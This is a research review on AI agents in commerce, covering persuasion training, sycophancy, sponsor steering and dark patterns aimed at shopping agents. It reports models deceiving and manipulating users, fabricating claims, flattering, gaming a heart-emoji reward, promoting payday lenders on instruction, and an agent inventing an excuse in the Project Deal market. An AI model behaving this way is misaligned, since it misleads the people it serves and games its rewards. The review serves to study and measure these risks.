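Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues gave the model a private space to think before answering, some of its reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but more often it justified whatever the training had rewarded.

### How realistic were the users?

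The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues chose settings where bad behaviour would be rewarded. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful action consistently had a good experience afterwards. Language models supplied all the ratings. The researchers respond that their result requires only a small minority of real people to reward such behaviour with high ratings, because the model can learn to identify them.

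The researchers did not test real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They cite work by Wen and others, in which training on approval from real people had similar effects in lower-stakes tasks. They also could not test the theory's prediction that influencing users is more rewarding over longer horizons. Most of their conversations had one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns did not make the model much more harmful, but that training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about better methods.

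### Selling to simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a situation closer to the retailer's, in which sellers compete for the same customer. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay true to the source material.

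For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and each chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 products not used in training and ran similar tests for elections and social media.

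The best-known result in "Moloch's Bargain" is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The sales figure comes from the version trained by imitation, whose pitches won 56.26% of head-to-head choices against the same model's pitches before training, 6.26 points better than an even split. Misrepresentation rose only 5.7% for that version. The 14.0% rise comes from the version trained with text feedback, which won 55.93% of choices. Each simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so the test doesn't show whether a shop would sell more overall.

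The percentages for deception are relative increases, mostly from low starting points. The table gives the share of messages that an AI judge, GPT-4o, flagged, with the relative change in brackets:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Imitation | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
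| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
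| Harmful encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57.1%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15, but Qwen gained almost nothing, as that version won only 50.08% of choices. Llama's social media posts became more popular while its disinformation fell. Most of the rates rose, but the link between winning and deceiving is weaker than the headline suggests.

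"Disinformation" here means any number that does not appear in the source, so it covers accidental errors as well as deliberate ones. One flagged post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article had reported at least 78. The misrepresentation measure is closer to what would worry a shopper. For instance, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

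El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. They recruited participants online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. These participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair written by Llama before text-feedback training and the other after. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the result with simulated customers. The significance test treated every choice as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than reported.

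This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can make pitches more appealing to real people, but weak evidence that deception made them more appealing. At the measured rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches written after training would have contained a misrepresentation, so most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The participants also didn't spend any money. They only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

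### Simulated people and AI judges

Some of El and Zou's simulated customers were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they repeated the experiment with plain demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou checked a small sample by hand and found the judge fairly reliable on most measures, but it missed four of ten cases of harmful encouragement.

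Simulated customers may also be too easy to sell to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared their responses with those of real customers at 595 points in sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the purchase 75.2% of the time, compared with 45.3% for real customers. When the agent pressed for a decision, simulated customers resisted in 10.7% of cases, compared with 18.9% for real customers. After a neutral question, the two groups behaved similarly.

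This finding suggests that the training experiments may overstate how well manipulation works, because real customers might punish pushy tactics that simulated customers reward. But a company that trains its agent on simulated customers because they are cheap and don't complain could still end up with a pushy agent, even if pushiness loses sales with real customers.

### Hearts as a reward

Meta has trained a much larger model on the reactions of real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the team first trained a separate model to predict which replies would. They then trained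 a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using separate rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the model, each of which answered at least a million prompts. A small weight on hearts in training raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The tone became more positive and "bubbly". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Training for hearts conflicts with safety partly because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

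The model also began to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies when training put too much weight on hearts. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to imitate the ending. This is far milder than telling someone to skip medication, and the study does not report targeted manipulation. But it does show that a large model trained on real customers' reactions can learn to get positive reactions without satisfying the customers.

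### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a widely used product came a few months earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

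OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why a ChatGPT update was sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the sole cause.

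The checks before release also failed. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to pass. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

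OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user ratings are good. It could correct the update within days largely because so many people saw the flattery. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, as in the therapy experiment, far fewer people would have noticed.

### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

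There is some evidence against the explanation that people reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from Meta, examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

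Chatbot Arena, one of the three collections, is an important exception to the averages. It consists of votes by ordinary users on answers to their own questions, so it is the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button. When those users had made an unsound claim about a moral or personal matter, the difference in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. The difference for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. A company that trains on its customers' votes may therefore reward agreement most in conversations about quarrels and wrongdoing, where an honest second opinion would be useful.

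Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two sources of sycophancy that don't depend on user ratings. The first is the AI judges that many developers use to score answers during training. A small model trained on a judge's scores agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge was told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness than when it was told to play them down. The second is information about the user. Across 14 finished models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A shop that gives its agent each customer's history could see this second effect without training the agent.

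### Newer models trained to persuade

Williams and colleagues, and El and Zou, used models far weaker than those companies now deploy. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied the question again with somewhat newer but still small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The model being trained played the prosecutor, and a larger model played a juror. After each of three exchanges, the juror reported how likely it was to convict. The training reward was almost entirely the change in that likelihood. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had made something up.

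Training made the prosecutor much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror, who began at a 10% chance of conviction, the 8-billion-parameter model raised that chance by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The fabrication carried over to two tasks outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving advice about nutrition. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) likewise reports strategic deception by language models that bargain in simulations.

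The tactics most closely associated with changing the juror's mind included false and coercive ones, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between them. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the courtroom role. A sales agent trained this way might give a customer false information without any internal sign that it was deceiving them.

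Wei and colleagues had more success with safeguards than Williams and colleagues. Teaching the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for bad tactics. With these, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. A retailer could use its product data to check an agent's claims in a similar way. But it would have to rely on another model's judgement to detect pressure on an anxious customer, and in the booking experiment that kind of filter missed the subtler steering.

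## Can a company's agent steer people against their own interests?

A company doesn't need to train an agent on customer reactions to make it pushy. It can simply write a sales target or a list of sponsors into the agent's instructions. How much customers lose then depends on how often the agent tries to steer them against their interests, how often it succeeds and how much each success costs them:

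average harm per conversation = a × s × h

The average harm per conversation is a × s × h, where a is the share of conversations in which the agent tries to steer the customer against their own interests, s is the share of those attempts that change the customer's decision, and h is the average loss from each changed decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retailer's agent pushes an unnecessary £40 warranty in 30% of its chats and persuades one in ten of those shoppers to buy it. The average harm is 0.3 × 0.1 × £40, which is £1.20 per chat, or £1.2 million over a million chats. Most experiments measure only one or two of these quantities, and multiplying figures from different experiments would be misleading because the models, tasks and instructions differ.

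### Commission steering

Commission steering means favouring the option that pays the deployer best. A travel site might earn 10% on one hotel and 20% on another that suits the traveller slightly less well. Booking sites could already place the better-paying hotel at the top of a list, but the traveller could scroll past it. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that an agent compresses the list into a sentence of advice, which leaves no listing to tag as "sponsored". The site's own sales figures don't reveal the problem either, because bookings rise whether the agent found a better match or talked the traveller into a worse one.

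An agent can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about the sponsored product's strongest feature. If the sponsored washing machine is quiet but wastes water, the agent could ask how much noise matters and never mention water. The shopper answers truthfully, and a separate program with no information about the sponsor then recommends the quiet machine. The demonstration used only synthetic shoppers, so it doesn't measure how often this happens or how much it harms anyone.

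### How readily models favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the flight test, the instructions described the model as a booking assistant for a site with three sponsoring airlines. The model saw two flights to Mumbai with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Three further tests used the same kind of instructions:

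| The user's situation | What the model did | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants help choosing a flight | Recommended the dearer, sponsored one | 47% | 53% |
| Asks to book the cheaper flight | Brought up the sponsored one anyway | 42% | 45% |
| Same request, sponsored flight brought up | Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship | 72% | 69% |
| Has a maths problem the model can solve | Promoted a sponsored study service | 68% | 31% |
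| Is in financial distress | Promoted a payday lender | 96% | 100% |

No real travellers or borrowers read the advice, so these figures show only how often models try to steer people. In the last two tests, the instructions explicitly told the models to promote the sponsors, so the near-universal promotion of payday lenders shows that the models obeyed the deployer rather than that they tend to do this unprompted. It also shows that their safety training did not stop them.

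Such rates depend on details of the experiment. In an early run by Maier and colleagues, a technical limit cut off the AI judge's answers, so the flight test appeared to show sponsored recommendations only 4.7% of the time. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

Users could defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When they did, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1% of trials, and the OpenAI models never did. But a user has to suspect a bias before asking, and the test included only two flights, both visible to the model. A table offers less protection if the agent chooses which flights to include. It also does little for someone in debt if the problem is that the agent suggested a payday loan at all.

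### The TourMart audit

Liu proposes a way for a travel company or regulator to measure commission steering in a particular agent. One language model plays the booking site's agent, instructed to maximise the site's commission. Another plays a traveller and reads two descriptions of the same holiday package, first the agent's sales message and then a plain template that gives the price, the commission rate and any extras. After each description, the traveller model scores how well the package seems to suit the traveller, how trustworthy the message seems, and how risky and urgent the purchase seems.

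A fixed formula then decides whether the traveller accepts:

v − p + m ≥ t

The package is worth v to the traveller and costs p, and the traveller requires a surplus of t. The message adjustment, m, combines the four scores. For a traveller with a budget of £1,000, raising the perceived fit by a full point adds £30. The setting λ (lambda) determines how much the message counts, and κ (kappa) caps m as a share of the budget, which is 5% at the baseline settings. The amount of steering is the share of packages accepted after the sales message minus the share accepted after the template.

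When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters played the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, a net gain of 11 packages out of 143. With a smaller Llama model, it raised acceptance by 3.5 points, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main test. A later run with 270 packages gave a significant increase of 3.0 points.

Liu suggests that a compliance report could state the main result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. This figure would overstate the result, because the audit selected packages close to the traveller's threshold, where a message could plausibly change the decision, and most real bookings may not be so close. However, the audit holds the package fixed, so it misses any steering through the choice of package. The agent was also reluctant to sell, and refused or hedged in 55.9% of its messages, according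 to an automatic check. The template states the commission rate, so its lack of sales language is not its only difference from the sales message.

Both travellers were language models applying a formula, and Liu warns that the result is not direct evidence about customers of a real booking site. The audit is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for estimating how many customers either one would mislead.

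### Does manipulation in one setting predict it in another?

A retailer might hope to choose a trustworthy model by checking how often it manipulates people in a standard test. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding examined whether the results of such a test would carry over to other tasks. They scored 13,590 scenarios involving six leading models and six tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling a used car. In one sale, a model advertised a car with 150,000 km on the odometer as having 90,000. The researchers varied the promised reward, how much manipulation would help, and the instructions, which ranged from banning manipulation to explicitly permitting it.

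They then ranked the models by how often each one manipulated in each of five tasks, and compared the rankings. On the scale they used, 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. The average was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most often in debates did so least often in sales.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no general tendency to manipulate. But they tested only six models, so each comparison is imprecise and the data can't rule out a modest general tendency. The data do show that a company would learn little about its sales agent from a debating test.

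The effect of instructions also depended on the task. In bargaining, GPT-5.5 lied in 41% of cases under minimal instructions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 6%. None of the six models lied when lying was explicitly banned. In debate, sales and committee work, the wording of the instructions mattered less than how much a false claim would help the model succeed.

### A trial of harmful advice

Measuring how often people give in requires human participants. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal, with instructions that awarded 100 points for winning the user over to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third agent had the same goal and a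 list of psychological tactics such as flattery, urgency and guilt.

Each participant made three decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. The purchase decisions were about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. In each, one of the four options met the imaginary buyer's needs. The others resembled a scam, exceeded the budget with unneeded features, or looked cheap at first but led to costly subscriptions. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

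| Agent | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The study's abstract gives purchase rates of 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the first manipulative one, which differ from those in the table. The table's figures come from the detailed results, where all the outcomes add up to 100%.

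The percentages are shares of decisions, not of people. A harmful shift also includes moving from one harmful option to another, so the 60% figure for the manipulative agents includes decisions in which the user's first choice was already harmful. Part of the gap between the manipulative and neutral agents comes from the neutral agent's good advice, which improved 31.7% of purchase decisions, compared with about 5% for the manipulative agents.

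The ratings are a more direct measure of the manipulation's effect. With the first manipulative agent, the average rating of the product it was pushing rose from 5.5 to 7.0 out of 10, and the best product's average fell from 6.4 to 5.8.

Sabour and colleagues argue that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, because giving the agent a list of tactics made little difference to people's decisions. But even the agent without the list had instructions to consider the user's emotions and the weaknesses associated with their personality, and it had their scores on a personality test. The trial therefore doesn't show what an agent given only a sales target would do.

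The study measures success well but provides little evidence about harm. The scenarios were hypothetical, participants didn't spend any money, and the researchers excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, who might be easier to influence.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose an eBook from a real catalogue. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

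| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

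Choosing at random would give about 20%. The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told it to persuade. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce its success, although that comparison is between two studies run a few weeks apart. Hiding the intent to persuade reduced sponsored choices by about a third, but it also halved the detection score, which was already low. Results did not differ significantly between the five models.

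The chatbots rarely made things up. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. A shopper who checked every claim about the recommended book might therefore find nothing wrong, because the chatbot steered her by how it described the alternatives.

Yet the experiment found little harm. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the rest on average. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. The harm could be greater outside the experiment, because a real shop would be more likely to promote the books with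 the highest margins, and because choosing the wrong washing machine or loan costs far more than choosing the wrong book.

### More attempts don't always mean more success

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured attempts at manipulation and their success in the same experiments. It involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with different versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The versions had the same hidden goal, but one was told to use manipulative techniques such as fear and guilt, and the other was told not to deceive or invent information. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

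In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% for the version with only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds, and both did better than the cards. In the investment task, the first version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. In the supplement task, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

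A company that counts manipulative phrases in its agent's chats without also measuring outcomes may therefore misjudge how much influence the agent has. The count is still worth having. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it bypasses a person's reasoning.

Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, which is another reason not to generalise from one group of users. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious. Deliberately causing real losses would be unethical, so experiments like this can measure whether people are willing to act on bad advice, but not the harm that would result.

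### Are agents more persuasive than people?

Two meta-analyses suggest that AI is about as persuasive as humans. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials that found AI as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, and a later meta-analysis of eight studies that found no significant difference overall.

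Akbulut and colleagues cite newer experiments, by Hackenburg and others and by Schoenegger and others, in which models could be more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. The averages in the reviews include older and weaker models, which may partly explain why the results differ.

The source of the advantage matters as much as its size. In Hackenburg's large experiments, models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts, and tailoring messages to the individual added little. However, a study by Matz and others found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked considerably better than general ones. If models persuade mainly through facts, a persuasive agent may also be an informative one, provided the facts are true and fairly selected. The book experiment shows how an agent can select facts unfairly even when they are mostly true.

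Nor does an agent need to outperform a good salesperson to change a market, since it can hold so many conversations at once.

### Advertising in today's assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It extended them to 31 European markets in August, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed companies' positions as of May and found that the official documentation of the main assistants describes clearly labelled sponsored units. In ChatGPT, the ads may appear below the answer for people on the Free plan or Go, the cheaper paid plan. Meta states that it may use people's interactions with its AI to choose which ads they see, but its documents do not mention paid placement in Meta AI's answers.

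This arrangement resembles the book experiment's search page more than its persuasive chatbot, because the ad is separate from the advice. Outside measurements are consistent with this. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that the answer didn't cite the advertiser as a source in 96% of placements, and that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the question. Ads were common even on sensitive subjects, appearing with 28.7% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. Payment could still affect an answer that doesn't cite the advertiser, but so far the evidence of paid steering comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the instructions.

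If ChatGPT ever began steering people against their own interests, the way it gives advice would make the steering effective. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, in phrases like "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. The study did not test whether advertising affects these choices.

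The study does show why bias in product recommendations would be hard to test for. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so an auditor would need many repetitions to tell bias from chance. The auditor also couldn't rely on the programming interface that companies offer to developers. When the researchers sent the same question to ChatGPT's public website and its developer interface moments apart, the two sets of displayed sources had only 12% of their websites in common.

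### What users notice

A "dark pattern" is a design feature, such as a hidden opt-out, that misleads or pressures people into doing something they otherwise would not. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend the term to chatbot conversations in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply.

Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, intrusive questions, an overconfident tone and signs of a commercial motive. Flattery, politeness and long-windedness resemble ordinary chatbot behaviour, and participants often missed them, especially when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement. Real users may notice less, because they don't have the neutral reply that participants had for comparison.

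The larger trials had similar results. In the book experiment, only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although 80% of the products they then named really were sponsored. In the trial of harmful advice, most people called the manipulative agents helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those with the first manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, as did 29% of those whose agent had the list of tactics.

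Shi and colleagues cite earlier research on websites that found that mild dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service without much protest, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. A company that wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to prefer subtle methods.

Most participants resisted the dark patterns they recognised, but some accepted or even preferred them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. This matters for companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. If a company earns more the longer people stay on its app, it may gain from an agent that responds to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or asking another question. A lonely user may feel that the agent cares about her even when it is keeping her from going to bed.

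Such attachments can do much more harm than a bad purchase. Shi and colleagues mention reports of a Belgian user who died by suicide after emotionally coercive exchanges with a chatbot, and of a 75-year-old man in China whose attachment to an AI companion almost ended his marriage. Individual reports can't establish how common such harm is, or how much of it chatbots caused.

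## What happens when AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf?

In the experiments on persuasion, people read the chatbot's messages and then made the choice themselves. But if a shopper sends her own agent to find a washing machine, the retailer's agent may communicate only with that agent. She says what she wants, software does the searching, comparing and haggling, and the machine is delivered.

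Using an AI agent to buy or sell could work in a person's favour, because the agent can compare far more offers than she would have the patience for. But she also gives up the chance to notice that something is wrong or to change her mind halfway through. How much that harms her depends on how well her agent represents her and on what the other side's agents do.

### A second-hand market without human approval

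Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and goods. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions.

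The agents then posted listings on the company's messaging system, made offers and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly, but could have avoided the purchase by asking him one question. Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a house move to excuse a late reply.

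Anthropic ran four such markets at the same time with the same people and goods, but the deals counted in only one. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, sellers with Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more than those with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about 12 or 13% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, an agent running on Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while an agent running on Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

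Participants' instructions about tactics affected the results less than the choice of model, which they had no say in. Some had asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others had told them to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

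They also seem not to have noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They answered after seeing the results of all four markets, a comparison that ordinary customers never get.

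This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so unfair deals in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Also, 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for the stronger model.

Most participants were satisfied with their agents and said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some of these trades would probably never have happened otherwise, since few people would bother to negotiate over a bag of ping-pong balls. For someone clearing out a cupboard, a slightly low price may well be better than no sale.

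But the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents. They were trading with colleagues and spending money their employer had given them, so nobody had much reason to exploit anyone. Anthropic points out that companies would give their agents different incentives, and says it does not recommend deploying agents this way, without human approval.

### Shops that steer the buyer's agent

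Most shopping agents will visit websites designed to sell what the site's owner wants to sell, rather than trade with a colleague's agent. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with such sites, using nine imitation marketplaces. Each task asked for a product that fit certain requirements and preferences, such as the cheapest laptop with a given set of features, and exactly one product in the shop was the best match.

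Agents shopped from the same catalogue in two versions of a shop. The neutral version did not favour any product. The other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, urgency messages and drip pricing, which means revealing part of the cost only late in the purchase. The shop never stated anything false, and the agent could find every relevant fact before buying. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques.

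The test counted any product other than the single best one as a failure, and the failed purchases often met all the stated requirements, so that drop does not mean that four-fifths of customers would suffer a serious loss. The shops also used all eight techniques at once, which makes the test harder than shopping on many real sites. But sponsored placement alone was enough to worsen purchases in the general-retail shop, where GPT-5.6 Sol always bought the best product when the shop was neutral, but only 63.3% of the time when sponsored placement was added.

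Li and colleagues traced the failures to how the agents made decisions. In one test, the researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Agents had already seen and rejected the product in most runs before the move, so the new position must have changed how they judged it.

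Another test varied the order of the user's preferences. When a request mentioned low weight and long battery life, the agent usually treated whichever came first as more important, even though the user had not ranked them. A short request always leaves gaps like this. People who shop for themselves fill the gaps as they go, but an agent may fill them based on something as arbitrary as word order, and the user may never find out.

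The agents also stopped looking too soon. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs. With the sales techniques switched on, it failed in all 50 runs, each time buying something from the first page.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested AI agents and people on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. On sites made for the experiment, these tricks worked on six agents in 60 to 79% of tasks and on people in 31%. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents against 14 tricks, including a warranty that the shop silently added to the basket. The tricks worked 41% of the time on average.

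Both studies found that more capable agents could be easier to trick. Cuvin and colleagues describe an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash that was shown a pop-up ad for a particular air fryer. When the agent was allowed only a little reasoning, it dismissed the ad as marketing and bought a different model. When it was allowed much more, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it as a possible sign of quality, and bought the advertised model. In the experiments by Ersoy and colleagues, the two agents that fell for the most tricks, about 70% each, were also among the best at completing tasks. Some weaker agents avoided the tricks only because they got stuck before checkout.

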